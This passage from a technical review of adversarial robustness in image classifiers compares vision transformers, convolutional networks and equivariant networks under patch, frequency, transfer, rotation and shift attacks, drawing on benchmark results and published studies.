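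The best use of extra computation is to increase network size (N) and dataset size (D) at about the same rate. For the best images, the fitted exponents are 0.48 and 0.52, so with ten times the computation, the network should be three times as large and the dataset 3.3 times as large. By this rule, the previous record network, with 267 million parameters, was too big for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest network, WideResNet-94-16 (94 layers, each 16 times the basic width), reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

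The fitted curves level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, at least a hundred million times what the 73.71% network needed. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data and come from a single family of networks, so they cannot show what a different architecture would achieve.

A test on people provides some separate evidence for the ceiling. Three members of Bartoldson's research team tried to classify the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the best network. Assuming they would have classified all the other images correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Leaving those out raises the network's score to 79.49%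 and the human estimate to 96.46%.

The study is small, and the attack targeted the network rather than people, so the two 90% figures may agree this closely partly by luck. Still, invalid images would limit every architecture. The separation between CIFAR-10 classes seems to allow a perfectly robust classifier, but even that classifier would have to give some altered images labels that people would reject.

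### The architectures behind the records

The public leaderboard RobustBench no longer lists every record result. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the most recent network on RobustBench dates from 2024. The table gives RobustBench's leading ℓ∞ results on three datasets and a higher ImageNet result published elsewhere.

| Dataset | ε | Network | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% |
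| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% |
| ImageNet (RobustBench) | 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 62.12% |
| ImageNet (published elsewhere) | 4/255 | ViT-g | 71.0% |

The ViT-g figure comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). They adversarially trained a plain vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection, showing it 5.12 billion images at low resolution before finishing on ImageNet at higher resolution. They report beating the previous robustness records by 11.4 points for ℓ∞, 14.2 for ℓ2 and 12.9 for ℓ1, so the gain in one norm did not come at the expense of another. But they enlarged the network and the dataset together, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

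The third row of the table needs a correction. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added an operation to already trained networks that suppresses small variations of each feature around its mean. It reported new records on all three datasets, including 75.28% on CIFAR-10. RobustBench later lists 73.10% for that network, after an attack that replaces the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients. This is below the 73.71% for the network without the operation. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists 42.25% with the operation and 42.66% without it. In both cases the apparent gain came from a weak attack. The ImageNet record relies on the same operation, so the 59.56% reported for the network without it is the safer figure.

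Differences in training data explain the pattern in the table more simply than the idea that convolution suits small images and attention suits large ones. The best transformer on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, an XCiT, scores 57.58%, but it did not train on generated images. Singh and colleagues moved their large ConvNeXt from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 in a similar way, also without generated images, and reached almost the same score, 58.17%.

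The CIFAR-10 record also rose by almost 30 points without a new type of architecture, from the 44.04% that the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scores under AutoAttack. That network is a wide residual network too.

### Searching through 6,466 architectures

Comparisons of famous networks cover only a few designs. For *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked every distinct network in a standard collection built for architecture search, the automated search for good designs. Each network repeats a small module called a cell, which has six connections. Each connection is a 1 × 1 convolution, a 3 × 3 convolution, an averaging step, a direct copy or nothing. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct. All the networks share one training recipe, which does not include adversarial training.

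Jung and colleagues examined 408 networks with two 3 × 3 convolutions per cell and no 1 × 1 convolutions, all with the same number of parameters. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over several attacks and radii, ranged from 21% to 40%. The most robust networks mostly had their convolutions in sequence. A single convolution connecting a cell's input directly to its output seemed to make networks less robust.

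The networks in this twofold range are equal in size but not in clean accuracy, so some may have low accuracy under attack simply because they are poor classifiers. Two searches through the collection, one for clean accuracy and one for accuracy under FGSM, better indicate what structure can add at similar clean accuracy. The table gives average results for the networks each search found, with all attacks at 1/255. APGD is the form of PGD used in AutoAttack.

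| Search target | Clean | PGD | APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.65% | 41.17% | 18.74% | 69.59% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 93.86% | 48.27% | 23.18% | 69.47% |

The FGSM search lost 0.8 points of clean accuracy and gained 7.1 points under PGD and 4.4 under APGD, but it gained nothing under the gradient-free Square Attack. FGSM was also a poor way to find the most robust designs, since the best network in the collection kept 54.02% accuracy under APGD.

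It is uncertain how much of this would hold under adversarial training. The radius of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10, and differences between normally trained networks at small radii have tended to disappear at larger ones. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) provides a more relevant benchmark, for architecture search with adversarially trained networks.

### What each change has gained

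Better training can shrink the robustness gap between two architectures. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), ViT-B reached 28.81% accuracy under AutoAttack and Swin-B reached 37.91% after ten epochs of ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet. An improved training method raised them to 34.62% and 38.61%, reducing the gap from 9.1 points to 4.0.

Plain transformers may gain more from longer training, because adversarial training takes more computation when a model has weaker built-in assumptions, as Xu, Yu and colleagues argue in *MIMIR* (2023). This fits the results of Singh and colleagues, where extending training from 50 to 300 epochs added 4.8 points for the small ViT and 2.1 for the small ConvNeXt, both with patch inputs.

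The table collects gains in AutoAttack accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Change | Networks | Dataset | Gain (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial instead of normal training | Wide residual networks | CIFAR-10 | 44.0 | RobustBench |
| Normally trained starting point, strong augmentation, six times as many epochs | Small ConvNeXt; small ViT | ImageNet | 11.5; 12.2 | Singh and colleagues |
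| Much larger network and dataset | Previous record to ViT-g | ImageNet | 11.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| GELU instead of ReLU | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 9.1 | Bai and colleagues |
| Additional training images | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | RobustBench |
| Larger network, same generated images | ResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 7.6 | RobustBench |
| Three times as many parameters | ConvNeXt with ConvStem | ImageNet | 6.7 | Singh and colleagues |
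| Improved training method | Swin-B; ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.7; 5.8 | *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* |
| ConvStem, from random weights | Small ConvNeXt; small ViT | ImageNet | 0.5; 2.6 | Singh and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt instead of ViT | Small networks with ConvStem | ImageNet | 1.4 | Singh and colleagues |
| Redesigned residual network | WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | RobustBench |

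The architectural changes are all in the lowest rows of the table, except for the activation function, which makes no assumption about images. In these comparisons, convolution, attention and the choice of first layer have added between half a point and about three points, while changes to data, size or the training recipe have mostly added six to twelve.

The order of the rows is more reliable than the exact figures. The two datasets use different radii, and a gain from 30% is not equivalent to the same gain from 70%. The gains cannot be added together because each depends on the rest of the setup, and some rows combine several changes. The networks in the top row come from different projects and differ somewhat in size, but nearly all of that row's gain must come from adversarial training because the normally trained network scores 0.0%.

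The table also doesn't show how much adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared the robust networks on RobustBench with normally trained ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust networks averaged 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found a different balance between data and size across 36 vision models, most of them large. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, while a network ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%. The models had no adversarial training. The attacks were corruptions, masks and changes of style, with no search for the most damaging change to each image, so the figures describe something closer to average-case robustness.

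## Whether each architecture has its own weak points

When ConvNeXt and a vision transformer were given the same adversarial training, their robustness differed little under the attack used in training and more under attacks in other norms. The two families may therefore be vulnerable to different attacks. Experiments that keep the models fixed and vary the attack provide some evidence of this. Transformers suffer more from a single altered patch or a change to low frequencies, and convolutional networks suffer more from scattered pixel changes and high frequencies. It is less clear how much of this difference comes from attention and convolution, and how much from the way each network was trained.

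### How one patch can dominate attention

When an attention layer updates patch i, the weight on patch j is

α_ij = exp(Z_ij) / Σ_k exp(Z_ik),

where Z_ij is a score for how relevant patch j is to patch i. Because of the exponential, a patch with a higher score can take nearly all the weight. If 196 patches have equal scores, each gets 0.5%. If an attacker then raises one patch's score by 8, that patch gets 94%. A 3 × 3 convolution has no such weakness, because its weights stay the same for every image and each output depends on only nine positions.

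Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, tested this on matched networks, DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 trained with exactly the same recipe. They let an attacker set the pixels in whole 16 × 16 patches to any values. For comparison, they also applied natural corruptions such as noise to randomly chosen patches. The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified, among those that both had originally classified correctly.

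| Network | 1 adversarial patch | 2 adversarial patches | 4 adversarial patches | 96 corrupted patches | All 196 patches corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.6% | 59.3% | 87.2% | 18.2% | 49.8% |
| DeiT-S | 61.5% | 95.4% | 100% | 7.4% | 38.9% |

A single adversarial patch fools the transformer twice as often as the convolutional network, yet the transformer handles natural corruption better. Attention can give a noisy patch little weight, but an attacker can keep adjusting a patch until the model gives it a lot of weight.

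Gu and colleagues also tested networks that lack full attention. MLP-Mixer uses the same image patches but no attention, and attacking one patch fooled it 31.4% of the time, about as often as ResNet-50. Swin, which computes attention only within local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. Dividing the scores Z by a constant greater than 1 flattens the attention weights, and this made DeiT more robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy. In the example above, dividing by 2 would cut the attacked patch's weight from 94% to 22%. *PatchGuard* (2025) similarly reports that a transformer for brain scans was less vulnerable on images where its attention was spread over more patches.

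Part of the gap depends on the attacker aligning the patch with the transformer's grid. When the patch was placed at random, the fooling rate for DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still well above ResNet-50's. The grid also determines where a finished patch keeps working. Gu and colleagues took patches made for DeiT-Ti, a smaller transformer, and moved them without re-optimising them. The patches fooled the model 2.5% of the time after a sideways move of one pixel, but 29.2% of the time after a move of 16 pixels, which is exactly one grid cell. For ResNet-18, both figures were below 0.5%. A ViT applies the same weights to every grid cell, so a patch moved exactly onto another cell produces the same vector there, apart from the position vector.

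Components other than attention also matter. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues added group normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, to a ResNet-18 that already standardised its weights. The fooling rate rose from 51.3% to 71.1%, while clean accuracy barely changed. This 19.8-point increase is about two thirds of the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50.

### Concentrated and scattered changes

*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack that targets attention. The attack finds the patch that receives the most attention from other patches in the fifth layer, then changes its pixels to increase both the classification loss and the attention on that patch. Against convolutional networks, it chooses the patch with the largest gradients. Changing one patch reduced accuracy to 6.25% for DeiT-S and 24.00% for ResNet-50. Under PGD at a radius of 0.001, DeiT-S had been 18.7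 points more accurate than ResNet-50.

The gap was much smaller for larger networks. ResNet-152 kept 22.6%, while DeiT-B kept 22.1% when the attack used only the classification loss and 19.0% when it also targeted attention.

Fu and colleagues then let the attacker change a fixed number of pixels, 0.5% of the image (about one full patch), and varied how many patches those pixels could be spread over.

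| Network | 1 patch | 4 patches | 16 patches | 64 patches | All patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 7.89% | 3.61% | 1.44% | 2.64% | 3.57% |
| ResNet-50 | 24.00% | 6.93% | 1.24% | 0.16% | 0.16% |

The transformer, DeiT-S, is weaker than the convolutional network when an attacker concentrates the pixel changes and stronger when the attacker scatters them. When the attacker could change only a tenth as many pixels, DeiT-S did better in both cases.

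The size of each pixel change also affects which model is more accurate under attack. When the attacker could change each pixel in one patch by at most 8/255, DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. When the limit was 128/255, ResNet-50 did better, with 24.6% accuracy compared with 14.5% for DeiT-S.

This second reversal may not come from architecture. When Gu and colleagues limited a single patch to a strength of about 8/255, it fooled DeiT-Ti 11.2% of the time and ResNet-18 2.9% of the time. Fu and colleagues compared the same architectures at the same strength and found the transformer ahead, with 57.6% accuracy against 45.3%. Gu and colleagues had trained their networks alike and averaged over patch positions. Fu and colleagues used the official pre-trained models, which were trained with different recipes, and attacked the most sensitive patch. Either difference could explain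 the conflict. Both studies found that the small transformers are weaker against one patch of unlimited strength.

Adversarial training against ordinary pixel attacks reduces this weakness. In tests by Fu and colleagues, it raised accuracy under a one-patch attack from 4.0% to 22.5% for DeiT-Ti and from 12.7% to 23.5% for ResNet-18. The gap between them shrank from 8.7 points to 1.0. With two patches, DeiT-Ti still trailed ResNet-18 by 5.3 points.

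More recent patch studies seem to disagree about transformers, mainly because they use different attacks. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) tested patches that other researchers had optimised against three convolutional networks. The patches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 82.7% to 60.9%, but ViT-B/16's only from 85.1% to 82.7%. Kumar and Agarwal attribute the difference to global attention, but nobody had optimised the patches against a transformer, so the result shows only that they transfer poorly to one. The transformer had also done better against the texture patches of Bai and colleagues, which came from a fixed dictionary, until both networks were trained with similar augmentation.

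Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, appear to have optimised a separate patch for each of four ViT-B/16 transformers. The patches were very large, at 30% to 60% of the image size. The patches made a classifier pre-trained on a large labelled dataset miss a person 40.0% of the time, and one pre-trained with DINO, which uses no labels, miss a person 99.97% of the time. The study has no convolutional network for comparison, but it shows that vulnerability to patches can vary widely within one architecture.

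### High and low frequencies

A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, and high frequencies carry fine texture. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets its position.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built three attacks that change the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels. Each attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

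λ · d(x′, x) − L(θ, x′, y),

where d is the ℓ2 distance and λ controls how strong the attack is. They compared attacks at equal image quality, measured in decibels (dB). At 40 dB, a pixel typically changes by about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps, and at 50 dB by less than one.

The pixel attack was the most effective against the two ResNets, while the phase attack was the most effective against the ViTs and Swin. The phase attack put most of its distortion into high frequencies against ResNet-50 and into low frequencies against transformers. Limiting the attack to the highest frequencies made it more effective against ResNet-50 and less effective against ViT-B.

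A test that involved no attack supports the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues combined the phases of one image with the magnitudes of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these hybrids to the class of the image that supplied the phases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50.

The ranking depended on attack strength. When attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers matched or beat the ResNets under pixel changes but did worse under phase and magnitude changes. Above about 45 to 50 dB, where attacks rarely succeeded, the ViTs and DeiT-S did about as well as the ResNets under phase and magnitude changes.

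Training also shaped these profiles. A DeiT-S trained partly to imitate a convolutional network was, like the ResNets, most vulnerable to pixel changes. A DeiT-S trained without that imitation was more vulnerable to phase changes, like the other transformers. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* lists DeiT among the architectures that are especially vulnerable to phase changes, but in these tests that was true only of the DeiT-S trained without imitation. The networks were off-the-shelf models with different training recipes. The trends persisted among models trained only on ImageNet, but that controls for the data, not the rest of the recipe.

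The phase attack did more damage to the ViTs than the pixel attack did, even though an attacker who can set every pixel freely can produce any image that the phase attack produces. The pixel attack therefore missed more damaging changes that were available to it. Some of the transformers' apparent advantage under ordinary pixel attacks may come from this poor search.

### Attacks carried from one family to the other

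An adversarial image transfers if it was made to fool one network and also fools another. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) measured transfer between ViTs, ordinary ResNets, and Big Transfer models (BiT), which are ResNets pre-trained on a much larger image collection. The table gives the share of images that transferred on ImageNet, at a radius of about 16/255.

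| Images made for | Tested on a larger or smaller network of the same kind | Tested on ViT-L/16 | Tested on BiT-50 | Tested on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 43.7% |
| BiT-50 | 24.9% | 8.4% | – | 24.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.7% | 18.8% | 55.3% | – |

Images altered to fool ResNet-50 also fool another ResNet 86.7% of the time, but fool ViT-L/16 only 18.8% of the time. This supports the idea that different architectures have separate weak points. But the difference between convolution and attention does not fully explain which images transfer. Images made for BiT-50 fool ResNet-50 less often than images made for the transformer do, even though BiT-50 and ResNet-50 are both convolutional. Differences in pre-training and normalisation probably matter as well.

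Transfer measures only how often the same changes fool both networks, so low transfer does not show that either has fewer weak points. When Mahmood and colleagues attacked each network directly with APGD, its accuracy fell to 0%.

Mahmood and colleagues also showed that the weak points of the two families overlap more than the transfer figures suggest. Suppose a defender picks either a ViT or a BiT at random for each image. The best attack on the ViT alone fooled it every time and fooled the BiT 26.3% of the time, for an average of 63%, which would leave the defender with 37% robust accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues then attacked both networks at once by adding their gradients, after multiplying the transformer's gradient by its attention map, and succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet. An average that high is possible only if at least about 84% of the images fooled both networks. Changes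 that fool both therefore exist for most images, but an attack on one network isn't designed to find them.

Mixing the two families helped more against attackers without access to the gradients. Against one such attack, limited to 10,000 queries per image, the random pair improved robust accuracy by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 points on ImageNet. Some of this gain may come from the random switching, which gives the attacker inconsistent answers.

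Newer attacks transfer better between models. *NAT* (2025) trained an attack on VGG16, an older convolutional network, and fooled seven transformers an average of 25.0% of the time with one attempt per image and 53.5% with 40 attempts. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) found that attacks transferred between models at rates of 91.1% to 93.4% for ViTs and 72% to 82.4% for convolutional networks, so keeping a medical imaging model secret may offer little protection.

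Adversarial training makes adversarial images transfer much better between the architecture families. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made adversarial images at 16/255 and tested them on an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 with 68% clean accuracy.

| Images made for | Accuracy of the adversarially trained ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|
| Normally trained convolutional networks | 53% to 57% |
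| Normally trained small ViT | 48% |
| Adversarially trained convolutional networks | 17% to 22% |
| Adversarially trained small ViT | 7% |

Images made using a source network from the same family are still the most damaging, but how that network was trained matters more than its family. The radius is eight times the one used in training, so the results do not cover the small changes these networks learned to resist.

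### Why both families are vulnerable

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the vulnerability to the data. In their account, images contain patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Any network that uses these patterns becomes more accurate but also vulnerable. In their best-known experiment, they altered a picture of a dog until a network labeled it a cat, recorded "cat" as its label, and trained a new network on many such pictures. The labels look wrong to a person, yet the new network learned to classify ordinary images correctly. The alterations must therefore contain real information about cats.

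On this view, a new architecture may rely on different fragile patterns, so different attacks would work against it, but it stays vulnerable as long as using such patterns improves accuracy. This fits the frequency profiles and the low transfer of attacks between normally trained networks. It also fits Awad and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training leads different networks to use the same broad features, such as an animal's head and legs. Their evidence is a few maps of which pixels influenced a network's output.

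*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) tested for fragile patterns specific to transformers. It trained a ViT only on images whose patches had been shuffled or individually rotated, which destroys most of the overall shape. The remaining patterns were still useful for classification, but relying on them made the network less robust.

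Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to interference between a network's features, which overlap because the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. An attacker who activates each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the target, as much as if the target were fully present. Random activations, like random pixel changes, would mostly cancel out.

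Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. The network stores more features per dimension when each feature appears in fewer inputs. Vulnerability rose with that number, except for a dip where features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension.

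Gorton and Lewis could measure overlap in ResNet-18 only indirectly, with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoder made smaller errors on more robust versions of ResNet-18, which suggests less overlap. PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last stage. Gorton and Lewis could not change the overlap directly, so they could not show that it causes vulnerability in ResNet-18.

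If overlap between features is the main cause of vulnerability, an architecture should matter mainly through the number of features it stores per dimension. The toy experiment varied the data but kept the network the same, so it did not test this. Earlier work found interference between features in several architectures, but that finding does not show how much of their vulnerability the interference explains.

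The two accounts are compatible. Gorton and Lewis explain the result with relabelled pictures by proposing that attacks activate overlapping combinations of useful features, so that result is consistent with both accounts. Training both architectures on the same images at several widths would be more informative. If overlap is the main cause, extra width should make both more robust, provided the added dimensions do not fill up with new features. If fragile patterns are the main cause, extra width should help little, and removing those patterns from the training images should make both more robust.

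## Equivariant networks attacked with rotations and shifts

Built-in symmetry should help most when the attacker can use only the transformations a network was designed to handle. Under such an attack, an exactly invariant classifier's worst-case accuracy would equal its clean accuracy. Equivariant image networks usually lose some accuracy under these attacks, and ordinary networks with suitable training have sometimes matched or beaten them.

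The standard test comes from Engstrom and colleagues, who found that the worst combination of a small rotation and shift lowered an ordinary convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2.80%. Rotation alone, by at most 30 degrees, lowered it to 24.71%. On ImageNet, the combined attack lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.96% to 31.42%. The angles that fool a network often lie in several separate ranges, so checking a few angles is not enough.

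### Three rotation-equivariant designs

In *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018) compared three equivariant designs with ordinary networks that had the same number of parameters. The G-CNN uses Cohen and Welling's group convolution and is equivariant to quarter turns and mirror reflections. The harmonic network (H-Net) builds its filters from circular wave patterns, which in principle makes it equivariant to rotation by any angle. The oriented response network (ORN) rotates its filters during convolution.

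The attacks rotated images by up to 10 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels. A separate attack, local warping, moved nearby pixels by slightly different distances to make the network choose a particular wrong label. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, counting only images the network had originally classified correctly.

| Dataset | Network | Rotation and shift | Rotation only | Shift only | Local warping |
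|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 6.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 92.6 |
| MNIST | G-CNN | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 80.1 |
| MNIST | H-Net | 20.5 | 4.8 | 17.6 | 77.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 88.4 | 77.9 | 88.8 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | G-CNN | 70.1 | 52.1 | 66.5 | 83.1 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 6.8 | 6.5 | 3.4 | – |
| ImageNet | ORN | 5.7 | 5.4 | 4.3 | – |

These figures are averages over all the transformations tried, so they do not measure worst-case robustness. With an average success rate of 3.4%, an attacker could fool anywhere from 3.4% of the digits to all of them, depending on how the successful transformations are spread over the images.

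The G-CNN did better than the ordinary network in every column. The H-Net did worse under rotation and far worse under shifts, although it has the broadest theoretical guarantee. Against local warping, the G-CNN's gain was 12.5 points on MNIST and almost nothing on CIFAR-10. This is unsurprising, since a warp bends each part of the image differently and does not belong to any of the built-in symmetry groups. Standard pixel attacks fooled almost all the networks completely.

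The large gain on CIFAR-10 is hard to trust. Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary network kept 88.54% accuracy under random shifts, but in Dumont and colleagues' tests, random shifts over the same range fooled a similar network 88.8% of the time. Dumont and colleagues also found that most attacks on the ordinary network failed on pictures of birds, and inferred that its features for birds were nearly invariant. A network that labelled almost every transformed image "bird" would produce the same pattern, with an attack success rate near 90% across ten classes. A mistake in preparing the transformed images could cause this, and the gain would then be poor evidence about symmetry.

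### Why the symmetry is imperfect in practice

An attacker can still fool a network that is invariant only to quarter turns by rotating the image to an angle in between. One such design runs four copies of the image, a quarter turn apart, through the same network and pools their features. If an attacker turns the image by 17 degrees, the copies are at 17, 107, 197 and 287 degrees, and none of them is upright like the training images. Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping*, measured 93.56% accuracy for this design on upright CIFAR-10 images and 66.46% on average over all rotations in steps of one degree. When the attacker could choose the worst angle for each image, accuracy fell to 20.22%.

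A finer rotation group leaves smaller gaps between the angles it covers. On rotated digits, a steerable network trained with random rotations had a worst-case accuracy of 98.39% with four filter orientations and 98.89% with sixteen.

Interpolation causes a second problem. After a 17-degree rotation, pixels fall between grid positions, so software has to estimate the new values. Copying the nearest pixel, averaging the four surrounding pixels (bilinear) and fitting a smooth curve (bicubic) give different images. For the pooled network, worst-case accuracy was 3.14% with nearest-pixel copying, 20.22% with bilinear interpolation and 27.88% with bicubic.

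Even quarter turns can fail if a layer lowers the resolution. Suppose a layer takes the maximum over 2 × 2 windows, moving two pixels at a time from the top left corner of a 5 × 5 image. The windows never reach the last row or column. After a quarter turn, different pixels occupy those positions, so the layer ignores a different part of the picture. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, prove that a layer with input width i, window width k and step s preserves quarter turns only if

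(i − k) mod s = 0,

which means that the last window ends exactly at the edge. With 3 × 3 windows and a step of two, an image 33 pixels wide satisfies the condition and one 32 pixels wide does not. They trained a small "invariant" network to tell an image from its own quarter turn. It succeeded perfectly at 32 pixels and could not do it at 33.

The researchers varied the input size to compare exact and approximate symmetry in otherwise identical designs. They trained the networks on mostly upright images and tested them on images rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

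| Network | CIFAR-10, upright | CIFAR-10, average of four turns | ImageNet, upright | ImageNet, average of four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.20% | 52.68% | 70.00% | 48.10% |
| Approximately equivariant | 94.80% | 79.19% | 72.48% | 60.01% |
| Exactly equivariant | 93.41% | 93.41% | 72.55% | 72.55% |

The exactly equivariant network's average accuracy across rotations is also its worst-case accuracy. Compared with that network, the approximately equivariant one was 1.4 points more accurate on upright CIFAR-10 images but 14.2 points less accurate on average across rotations. Edixhoven and colleagues found that training made the last layers less equivariant, even on tissue images with no natural upright direction, so training can partly undo an approximate symmetry.

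Shifts raise similar difficulties. *Group Equivariant Subsampling* (2021) restores exact symmetry by using the feature map's content to choose which positions to keep, so the selected grid moves with the image. A related method makes transformers invariant to whole-pixel shifts that wrap around the edges, but a half-pixel shift creates new pixel values and breaks the guarantee. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) removes frequencies too high for the coarser grid before each time it reduces resolution. It also uses attention whose weights come from sums over all positions, and a shift leaves these sums unchanged. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for three versions of one small transformer under wrap-around shifts.

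| Version | Clean | Worst whole-pixel shift | Worst half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.4% | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| Content-based subsampling | 68.4% | 68.4% | 62.9% |
| Alias-free | 70.5% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

The alias-free network is nearly immune to an attack that lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by about 20 points, and it loses no clean accuracy. This is good evidence that architecture can reduce worst-case vulnerability when the attack closely matches the built-in symmetry.

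But real cameras do not wrap images around. When a camera turns slightly, new pixels enter on one side and others disappear, so the exact guarantee no longer holds at the image's edge, though much of the benefit remains. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested an alias-free convolutional network with realistic shifts of this kind on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. At a shift size of one pixel, an attacker could change its predicted class for 2.7% of images, compared with 13.6% for ResNet-50 and 6.6% for DINOv2, a transformer pre-trained on a huge image collection. At nine pixels, the figures were 12.3%, 30.2% and 15.8%.

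Rotation also leaves empty corners, which software usually fills with black. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with filling the corners with mirrored pixels, and found that a network trained with one kind of filling did much worse when tested with the other. Lost image content is not the main reason ordinary networks fail, since the worst rotation and shift still lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 6.55% when a black margin kept the whole picture in view.

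### Training an ordinary network to be invariant

Training can target the same goal directly. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty, or regularizer, for changing the prediction when the image moves:

L(θ, x, y) + λ · max_g D( f(gx), f(x) ).

Here g ranges over small rotations and shifts, D measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Trying every g at each step would be too slow, so one version draws ten at random and uses the worst. A faster version draws only one.

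The tests used the same 775 combinations of rotation and shift as Engstrom and colleagues. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The G-ResNet is a residual network with group convolutions, and the ordinary network is a ResNet-32.

| Network | Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst case | SVHN, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% | 18.85% |
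| G-ResNet | Standard | 93.39% | 16.85% | 25.12% |
| Ordinary | Random transformations | 89.93% | 58.29% | 82.60% |
| G-ResNet | Random transformations | 93.08% | 71.64% | 84.90% |
| Ordinary | Random transformations and penalty | 89.33% | 73.50% | 90.69% |
| Ordinary | Worst of ten | 91.76% | 71.17% | 90.35% |
| Ordinary | Worst of ten and penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 92.71% |

With standard training, the equivariant network is barely more robust than the ordinary one. With random transformations, it leads by 13.4 points on CIFAR-10, so the equivariant architecture helps when both networks are trained the same way. Adding the regularization penalty to the ordinary network's training closes that gap, and combining the penalty with worst-of-ten training puts the ordinary network 5.8 points ahead. Two other specialised designs, which learn to undo a transformation before classifying, reached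 84.21% and 79.28% on SVHN with random rotations, also below the regularized network.

Yang and colleagues did not apply their penalty to the G-ResNet, so the experiment does not show whether an equivariant architecture would still improve robustness when combined with the best training. They also chose λ by worst-case accuracy on the test set, which slightly favours the regularized networks.

They prove that robustness to such transformations need not reduce clean accuracy. If a small rotation never changes the correct label, then with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss also has the lowest ordinary loss. This result does not apply to the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, because the attacker there can make one class look like the other. On SVHN, where digits naturally appear at various angles, the strongest training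 in the table raised clean accuracy from 95.48% to 96.13%, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points.

### Average and worst accuracy over all rotations

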